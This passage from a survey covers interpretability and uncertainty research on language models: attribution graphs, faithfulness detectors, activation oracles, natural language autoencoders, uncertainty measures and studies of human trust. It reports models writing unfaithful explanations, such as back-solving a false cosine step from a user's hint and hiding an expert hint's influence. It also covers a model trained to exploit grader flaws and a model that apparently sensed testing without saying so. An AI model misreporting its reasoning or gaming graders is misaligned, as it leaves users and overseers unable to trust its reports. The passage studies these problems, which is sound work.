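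A prediction about where an intervention will work is less likely to come true by chance. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the probability of the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break. They found this kind of planning in about half the poems they examined.

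The 26-head circuit also helped Wang and colleagues predict when GPT-2 small would make errors. Since the circuit relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating the other name should make the model choose wrongly more often. They added a sentence about Mary having a good day between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

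Broader tests give more mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence between pairs of features in their graphs with the effect of switching off the first feature in each pair, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The corrected replacement responded much like the original one layer after an intervention, but the differences grew quickly over later layers. Some of the agreement in the case studies is automatic because the procedure holds earlier features at the values the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's final answer, where agreement is not automatic.

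These successes are compatible with the tests on errors. The Sacramento experiment supports the claim that Texas features influence the answer, but it does not show that the graph contains everything that produced "Austin". Knowing that these features influence the answer may be enough to steer the model, but investigating a mistake requires knowing the influences that the error tests found missing from the circuit.

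### Evidence from models with billions of parameters

Automated searches already run on models with billions of parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B. On subtraction problems, circuits of different sizes matched that model's average performance almost perfectly. These searches identify which connections preserve the behaviour, but they do not provide the head-by-head account that Wang and colleagues gave for GPT-2 small. The misranking study did not test any models this large, so it is unclear how often misranking occurs in them.

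Researchers have also applied transcoders to open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a public software library, trained one for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, with replacement scores of about 0.8. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used transcoders on four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the smallest, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original 98.7 per cent of the time. Anthropic's figure was 50 per cent, but Anthropic deliberately chose varied prompts on which its model was unsure, while the prompts in this paper covered a narrow task.

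*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) extends the method to Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. It also reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", which fits recent evidence that neurons are more readable than researchers had thought. If so, researchers could build some circuits from the model's own neurons and avoid much of the error that a replacement model introduces. However, Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that transcoders clearly beat neurons on every measure they used in their 18-layer model.

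## Comparing a model's account with its internal computation

Even an incomplete circuit can show that a model's account of its own reasoning is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found clear examples by comparing Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanations of its answers with the attribution graphs for those answers.

### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum. In this path, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path determines the last digit. Here, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

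When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph contains no sign of it. The graph for "95" in that exchange contained the same set of features as the earlier graph, so the model hadn't switched methods for the conversation.

The last-digit feature also passed a test on a very different prompt. To complete a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and write 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model wrote 1998, which ends in 8, as the sum of 9 + 9 does.

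The model's account is partly right, because the model does use a memorised fact about 6 + 9. The graph is also incomplete, so it cannot rule out a carrying step elsewhere. But there is good reason to expect a mismatch, because nothing in training required the model's explanation to match its computation. As Lindsey and colleagues point out, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through whatever changes to its weights reduced its errors.

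### Working backwards from a hint

In another case, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote a chain of thought that gave the cosine as 0.8 and arrived at 4.

In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for dividing by 5 activated a feature for 4 / 5 = 0.8, so the model had worked backwards from the hint to find a step that would lead to it. Suppressing any of these groups of features moved the answer away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the number in the hint, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new number. The true cosine is about 0.755, so a reader who checked only that step might think the model had actually calculated a rough value.

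For comparison, the researchers gave the model a similar hint on a problem it could solve, which involved the square root of 0.64. In this case, the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64. The model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested, despite some second-guessing.

Hint experiments that examine only the model's text can show that a hint changed the answer and that the reasoning didn't mention it. This experiment also shows how the hint produced a particular false step. It doesn't show why the model used the hint at all, because the graph treats attention as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear guess about what they would find, which someone investigating an ordinary chain of thought would not have.

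### Checking stated reasons automatically

Reading graphs by hand is too slow for routine use. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) proposes using another language model to extract the concepts that an explanation cites. An interpretability method then checks each concept against the explained model's activations, and the faithfulness score is the share of concepts that pass.

NeuroFaith was first applied to questions that require an intermediate fact. To name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model would normally identify Ingmar Bergman and then Sweden. If the explanation cites Bergman, NeuroFaith searches the activations for Bergman using Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a prompt and has the model put it into words. The explanation counts as faithful if the name appears in at least one of the places searched.

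| Model | Questions answered correctly | Faithful explanations of right answers | Faithful explanations of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

Bhan and colleagues conclude that explanations tend to be more faithful when the model's answer is right, except in the smallest model. Even when the models answered correctly, the right intermediate fact appeared in their activations only 48 to 65 per cent of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes took shortcuts, such as a direct association between the film and Sweden. Patchscopes may also have missed some facts that were present in the activations.

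This version has the same weakness as a probe, since finding a representation of Bergman in the activations doesn't prove that the model used it. The version for classification is more convincing because it changes the activations and measures the effect. It finds a direction for each concept from the difference between average activations with and without the concept, then removes increasing amounts of that direction and measures how the answer's probability changes. For correct answers, the average score across the four models ranged from 54.6 to 96.0 per cent on news articles and from 53.0 to 94.8 per cent on legal provisions. Larger models did not consistently do better.

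Bhan and colleagues also tested NeuroFaith with an extension of Zaman and Srivastava's method, which plants a known reason for an answer. NeuroFaith beat two earlier kinds of faithfulness test in six of nine settings, which is encouraging but hardly decisive. Its score does not penalize omissions. If a model rejects a job applicant mainly for their age and slightly for their lack of experience, an explanation that cites only experience can score 100 per cent.

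### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from circuits

A chain of thought has many steps, so tracing a circuit for every token takes a great deal of computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents CIE-Scorer, a detector that reduces this computation by tracing circuits for only a few tokens in each sentence. It favours tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. CIE-Scorer traces the circuits using transcoders, and a small neural network turns each sentence's circuit into a vector.

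CIE-Scorer then builds two graphs of the same chain of thought, with a node for every sentence. One graph uses the circuit vectors, and the other uses the model's average activations while it processes each sentence. The distance $s$ between the graphs depends on how well the sentences match and how well the links between them match. Training minimises

$$(1-y)\,s + y\,\max(0,\, m - s)$$

where $y$ is 1 for reasoning labelled unfaithful and 0 for reasoning labelled faithful. This pulls the graphs together for faithful examples and pushes them at least a margin $m$ apart for unfaithful ones. The detector flags any new chain of thought whose distance is above a threshold.

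On reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B, CIE-Scorer correctly classified 69 per cent of logic examples, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best earlier method, and 78 per cent of examples about common misconceptions, compared with 68 per cent. It scored 77 and 78 per cent on algebra and biomedical questions, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which. A language model that judged only the text scored 73.7 per cent on algebra and 70.2 per cent on biomedical questions, so examining the model's internal computation added only a few points on algebra. CIE-Scorer's peak memory use was roughly half that of an earlier circuit-based detector.

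The accuracy figures are weak evidence that the detector finds real mismatches between text and computation. The people who labelled the examples could not see the model's computation, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as steps that seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance. If a chain of thought looked sensible but was false, like the cosine calculation, they might have labelled it faithful, and the detector would then have been trained to repeat the error. The "external" graph also comes from activations rather than from what the sentences assert. Shen and colleagues' result would be stronger evidence if it came from examples where researchers had planted the real cause.

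### Naming the variable and what would refute the claim

In a study published in September 2026, Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence stating that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations attributed their answers to the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases for three of the four models tested, and 6.4 per cent for the fourth.

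When the explanation doesn't mention the expert, the computation that writes it may be producing a made-up justification from the answer alone, or it may still be using the information about the expert. The text looks the same in both cases.

Eftekharizadeh therefore proposes that a claim about a self-explanation must specify the internal variable it concerns and the result that would refute it. "The model knows why it answered" does neither. "The explanation depends on which option the expert chose" specifies a variable, and a researcher can test it by taking activations from a run where the expert chose differently and copying them into the explanation run. As with other interventions, the result supports the claim only if the effect is larger than that of a matched control, in this case copying activations that carry the original choice.

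The choice of control matters a lot. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that predicted the expert's choice with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Changing the activations along this direction shifted the explanation run's predictions, but most of the effect had nothing to do with what the expert chose, because a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of it. The original direction also had a larger effect than a random direction with matching geometry, and many researchers would have accepted that comparison alone as proof.

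No test on the three main models gave sufficient evidence that the explanation used the expert's choice. A fourth model passed one test, but the changes to its activations were unequal in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the claim is "not established" rather than refuted. This standard is demanding, but mechanistic claims can meet a similar one. For example, the claim about 6 + 9 named a variable and would have failed if the edited citation had ended in anything but 8.

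### Whether models can report on themselves

Tests of introspection measure whether a model can report facts about itself more accurately than an outsider could work them out. In 2024, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether their answer to a question would favour the short term or the long term. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour, but the first predicted itself better. These predictions are easy to check by running the model. However, the method worked only on simple tasks, and correctly predicting an answer doesn't show how the model will reach it.

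In 2025, Lindsey tested reports about internal states more directly by adding a concept's activation pattern to a running model and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In those trials it detected the injected thought before the concept had appeared in its text, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. Lindsey could check the named concept against the injected one, but could not check the rest of the model's description, which may have been invented.

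*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes work in which Li and colleagues trained models to explain their own features and predict the effects of activation patching. The models explained their own computations better than other models could, which suggests some privileged access. Researchers can check the patching predictions by experiment, but the feature descriptions are harder to check because the reference labels may be wrong.

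### Putting activations into words

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model, fine-tuned to answer questions about the original model's activations. The researcher takes an activation $v$ from the original and adds it to the oracle's activation $h$ at a placeholder token, after scaling it to the same length:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The researcher then types a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for four models on about a million examples. The examples covered questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words before or after an activation. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

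The oracle's answers were checked on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty Gemma models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It also matched or beat the best prompt-only methods on two of the three kinds of secret.

Oracles are often wrong, and they tend to answer even when they have little evidence, because they were not trained to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text behind an activation and answer from that text, as any reader could. Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule this out by fine-tuning models on facts about 100 fictional people and then showing them only a name. Oracles for the open models recovered facts such as the person's favourite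 food about 14 per cent of the time, and Claude Haiku 3.5's did so 35 per cent of the time. An oracle's failure to mention a concept does not show that the concept is absent, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that fine-tuned oracles can fail to detect particular concepts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together, without needing questions with known answers. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a short description $z$, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average squared error $\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$, where AR is the reconstructor. For three Claude models, the reconstructor recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activations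 from the descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one of the verbaliser's descriptions by editing it. The description, of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the line break in the "grab it" couplet, mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to related words. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to Opus's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, sometimes with odd results such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

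Other descriptions led researchers to evidence that did not depend on the method. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in Russian.

The descriptions also include invented details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser might name a king whom the text never mentions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that training permits this because a description only has to identify the activation. A wrong king from the right dynasty may help the reconstructor just as much as a true statement. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) supports this argument with experiments in an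 artificial setting where the truth was known. Verbalisers and reconstructors consistently developed private codes, in which false wording carried information.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that, with more training, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also gained unsupported details. Its alternative, Flow-NLA, scores a description by the whole range of activations it could fit, which slowed the growth of these details while keeping the gain in usefulness. To deal with invented details, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which are more likely to be true.

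Checking a description against the prompt can catch invented details, such as a king the prompt never mentions, but it can't show whether the model holds a belief the description attributes to it. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't write this in its output. Such descriptions were more common for test transcripts than for real use, and they became rarer when researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the method can detect such beliefs. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same results. They are right that these comparisons can't distinguish such a state from a belief, although detecting either would help a developer who wants realistic tests.

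### When a reason is accurate at its own level

A model's stated reason can be accurate without describing the mechanism, just as a doctor can truthfully explain a diagnosis without mentioning their own neurons. To be accurate, the reason must refer to something the model represented, and the answer must have depended on it in the way the reason implies.

One of Lindsey and colleagues' medical examples meets this standard fairly well. Given a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, Claude 3.5 Haiku responded with a question about visual disturbances. Its explanation was that her symptoms suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before it answered, although the prompt never used the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's question changed to one about decreased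 appetite, which fits a bile duct problem. A clinician reviewing the question would gain little from the full graph, though it does show that pregnancy had more influence than any of the symptoms.

The model's reason for its question was less certain in the case of a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model asked about chest pain and cited the danger of a life-threatening heart condition. Features for that condition were active, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the danger had influenced its choice of question.

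A high-level reason can also be true but miss the main cause. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, including a bias toward chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for the grader's flaws contributed to this answer, and suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". But ordinary cooking features, which training had tied directly to chocolate, contributed more. "It wanted to please the grader" is therefore a partly accurate explanation, but if a developer removed only that goal, the model might still add chocolate to other recipes.

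For addition, the better explanation depends on what the user wants to know. The carrying method is enough to check whether 36 + 59 is 95, but predicting the model's mistakes requires knowing how it computes sums. The carrying account implies that the model should be especially reliable on a sum like 32 + 41, which has nothing to carry. But if the model estimates the size of the sum and computes the last digit separately, it could get 32 + 41 wrong by exactly ten whenever its estimate is off by more than five.

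## The model's uncertainty about its answer, and explanations of it

DARPA wanted users to be able to find out when a system fails and when they can trust it, but even a faithful explanation of one answer shows neither. Suppose a model diagnoses diabetes and faithfully explains that the patient's blood sugar was high. The explanation would be the same whether the model is right about 95 per cent of such patients or 60 per cent. The chance that an answer is right depends on how often the model is right across many similar cases, so it has to be measured separately.

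### Three sources of uncertainty

A model's answer may be uncertain because the model never learned the fact, in which case it should decline to answer or look the fact up. The question may also be ambiguous, as in "When was that building constructed?", and then the model should reply with a clarifying question. Or the question may have several good answers. A model told to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War may be equally likely to give either, but this uncertainty is harmless because both are right.

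Researchers traditionally divide uncertainty into epistemic, which more knowledge could remove, and aleatoric, which is inherent in the task. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) points out that language doesn't fit this division neatly, since one follow-up question can clear up an ambiguity.

### Four ways to measure it

The cheapest measure is **token probability**. The probabilities of the tokens in an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ combine into an uncertainty score:

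$$U = -\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Every extra token adds to the sum, so some versions divide by the answer's length. The score also depends on wording. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It is Paris" 0.4, each answer looks uncertain on its own, although the total probability of answering Paris is at least 0.9.

A chain of thought can inflate the probability a model assigns to its answer, because the text already points to a conclusion by the time the model answers. In an experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a model repeatedly reasoned about and answered questions about images, with its earlier answers still in view. After one round, the probability of its answer rose almost to 1, but its accuracy did not improve.

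**Stated confidence** is what the model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. Measuring it requires access only to the model's text. Some studies have found these numbers accurate, and others have found them too high.

Models can also express confidence in words such as "probably", but they use these words inconsistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many did not contradict it, then averaged these estimates for each hedge. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's averages were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's were off by 0.08 and 0.12.

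Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order across datasets, but partly because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A reader can therefore learn something from whether that model hedges, but much less from which hedge it uses.

**Agreement between samples** is measured by running the same prompt several times and comparing how similar the answers are. The method assumes that right answers resemble the other samples more than wrong ones do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested this assumption on eight datasets covering questions, summaries and database queries, and found it often holds. The assumption fails when a model has learned something false and repeats it every time.

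**Semantic entropy** also uses repeated samples, but first groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as one. If $p_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

If ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if no two did. Some versions also use the samples' token probabilities.

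| Measure | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text | One short run |
| Agreement between samples | Text | Several more answers, and comparisons between them |
| Semantic entropy | Text, plus token probabilities for some versions | Several more answers, and usually a second model to group them |

### Calibration

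A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

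Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 45 (75 per cent) right. It gives another 40 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 24 (60 per cent) right. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by each group's share of the answers, is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated without telling a user which answers to check. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and always states 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure that separation with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

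Semantic entropy can have a good AUC, but an entropy of, say, 0.90 nats is not the probability that an answer is correct. Estimating that probability requires checking how often the model is right at that level of entropy on questions with known answers.

### When the question is the problem

"Why Don't You Know?" compared 16 uncertainty measures on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions with GPT-5's help, and people checked them. One question in each set had a single right answer, one had several, and one was too ambiguous to answer.

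The score in the table shows how well a measure picks out bad answers. The researchers discarded up to three-quarters of the answers, starting with the most uncertain, and tracked the quality of the rest. A measure scores 0 if it does no better than discarding at random and 1 if it ranks the answers perfectly. For ambiguous questions, only a request for clarification counted as correct.

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
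|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |

On average across the models, all 16 uncertainty measures did worse when the uncertainty came from something other than missing knowledge. The scores were too high when a question had several right answers. If a model divides its probability equally between two correct answers, each has a probability of only 0.5, and repeated samples disagree although none is wrong. Ambiguous questions made the scores too low, because the models tended to choose one reading and answer it consistently.

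The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. That figure probably understates how often they would ask otherwise, since the prompt told them to provide only the answer, in one sentence. The instruction doesn't fully explain the low uncertainty scores, however, because a model that has to guess could still guess differently each time.

Some models were exceptions. Four of the measures for Llama 3.1 8B and seven for Qwen 2.5 14B did slightly better on questions with several right answers. The researchers suggest that smaller models may know only one of the answers and keep repeating it. GPT-4.1's stated confidence scored 0.855 on questions with one right answer but only 0.320 on the full mixture.

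Newer models may be better at this. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 with the five measures that need only text. Stated confidence was the best of these on the full mixture for both models. Its score for GPT-5.4 fell only from 0.625 to 0.542, while the next best measure fell from 0.745 to 0.385. Asking a recent model how sure it is may therefore be better than sampling when users' questions are often vague, although two models are limited evidence.

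### Finding the ambiguous words

A single score can't show the user what to clarify. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, present ShaQ, which divides the uncertainty among the phrases of a prompt. One language model picks out the ambiguous phrases and another writes possible readings of each. A third answers the prompt under every combination of readings, and a fourth groups the answers by meaning. The value of clarifying a set of phrases $A$ is the average fall in entropy:

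$$v(A) = H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{c_A}\bigl[H(Y \mid x, c_A)\bigr]$$

Here $Y$ is the answer and $c_A$ is a choice of readings for those phrases. ShaQ then applies the Shapley formula, treating each phrase as a member of the group.

In one example, a man in a suit walks into "the bank", and the model is asked whether he went to deposit money. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or a riverbank. If all four combinations are equally likely and the model answers "yes" only for a customer at a financial institution, the probability of "yes" is one in four and the entropy is 0.56 nats. Clarifying who the man is removes 0.22 nats on average if done first, and 0.35 if done after clarifying the bank. The Shapley value averages these, giving 0.28 for the man and the same for the bank, so together they account for all 0.56. Leave-one-out would give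 each phrase 0.35, for a total of 0.69, which is more than the original uncertainty.

ShaQ generates the readings of each phrase independently, so it can give weight to combinations that make little sense. In this example, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a robber makes the riverbank reading unlikely. ShaQ also can't attribute uncertainty to a phrase that the first model failed to pick out.

Lee and colleagues tested whether ShaQ's total could distinguish ambiguous inputs from clear ones. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier method. The difference was smaller on ordinary questions, where the AUCs were 0.66 and 0.61. These results are stronger evidence for the total than for the way ShaQ divides it among phrases.

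In a test of the division, a language model played a user who rewrote unclear questions using each method's feedback. With ShaQ, it changed 5.5 words on average, compared with 6.5 to 7.5 for the other methods, but the answers' entropy fell by only 0.04. A more encouraging example comes from a simulated medical interview, where ShaQ flagged "pretty dark" in a patient's description of phlegm and the doctor then asked whether it contained blood.

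### Following uncertainty through the reasoning

DARPA's AI Forge programme calls for models that represent their own uncertainty, and some evidence suggests that current models already do. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, incomplete information, conflicting evidence and a general category for everything else.

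The method starts with lists of words that express doubt or certainty. For each word, it estimates which direction in a middle layer makes the model more likely to write that word. For each of four categories of uncertainty, it then averages the directions for the doubt words and subtracts the average for the matching certainty words. Comparing the activation at each token with these four directions shows where each kind of uncertainty appears. The method needs the model's weights but no labelled answers or repeated samples.

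To predict errors, Braun and colleagues measured the activation's overall alignment with these directions at the end of the reasoning, then multiplied it by the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. They tested this score on Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, using 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, so they also compared answers of similar length.

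| Measure | AUC | AUC among answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| U-Space | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Length of the response alone | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy from ten samples | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Average next-token entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Counting tokens worked slightly better than semantic entropy, which needs ten samples, until the researchers controlled for length. U-Space stayed ahead after that control, so its directions add a little to token entropy.

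However, the comparison tests the combined score, not the four labels that make it an explanation. When Qwen3.5 answered a question about whether Hamlet was left-handed and loved Ophelia, the map sensibly showed incomplete information where the model wrote that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness. But it also showed ambiguity at the word "play", for no obvious reason. The map displays each category's share of the total, so every token gets a label even when the model is hardly uncertain.

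Braun and colleagues also added the directions to the models' activations, which made the models' answers to simple questions hesitant. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, this doesn't show that the directions caused the hesitation in an ordinary answer.

### Written accounts of uncertainty

A sentence such as "the two sources give different dates" is easier to use than a map of tokens. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes a paper on explaining the sources of uncertainty in automated fact-checking. Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model's output.

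A user can ask a model why it is unsure, but the reply is a self-explanation, which may be unfaithful. It is easier to test than most self-explanations. For example, if the reply gives a missing date as the reason, the user can supply the date, ask the question several more times, and check whether the answers now agree. If they still don't, the missing date was at most part of the reason.

### How explanations change people's confidence

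Most users see no uncertainty score and judge an answer by its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, the participants' estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing. The models' token probabilities had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78.

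Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. People were most confident with long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), less confident with short ones (34 words), and least confident with only a statement of how sure the model was. Longer explanations did not help them judge the answers, since the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement.

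Explanations can also make people more confident when predicting what a model will do next, without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

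In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems each, half of which DeepSeek R1 had answered wrongly.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
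| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept both right and wrong answers. Their figures support this only weakly. Seeing the reasoning made people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones, so their overall accuracy was 60.4 per cent, the same as for people who saw arguments on both sides. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance.

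Participants rated the one-sided arguments helpful 83 per cent of the time for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the actual reasoning. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written these arguments after the AI had answered.

People's preferences are also a poor guide to choosing a format for reasoning. In Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, 50 participants preferred reasoning laid out as a plan or a series of smaller problems, but they were better at finding planted errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they also more often reported errors in correct reasoning.

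In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checking facts were less confident in their judgements, right or wrong, when they had a model's explanation than when they had retrieved passages. Some participants in *Trust Me on This* (2026) ignored explanations when they felt they already knew the topic.

Explanations seem to help people judge a model's answers better when their wording matches the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their second experiment, selecting the cases in which the explanation's wording happened to match the model's token-based confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

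Developers could apply the same idea by having software choose the wording based on a measured score, instead of leaving it to the model. But if the score is wrong, the software could attach "I am sure" to an answer about the wrong building.

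## The uncertainty of the explanation itself

The explanation of a model's answer can be uncertain even when the model assigns that answer a high probability. Attribution scores, features and circuits are estimates that researchers calculate from a limited number of runs, under settings they chose, so someone who repeats the work may get a different result.

| Source of variation | How to check it |
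|---|---|
| Which parts of the prompt the method deleted | Draw new random deletions |
| Random model output | Run the same prompts again |
| Wording of the prompt | Reword it and repeat the explanation |
| The baseline that replaces missing text | Try another reasonable baseline |
| The seed of a sparse autoencoder, which sets its random starting weights | Train it again with a new seed |
| The prompts used to find a circuit | Redraw the prompts and search again |

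More runs reduce the effect of the first two sources of uncertainty, but they can't determine which baseline to use, because each baseline defines a different score. For example, Naudot and colleagues use an empty prompt as the baseline, while Chen and Guo use a bland sentence.

### Sampling error in one score

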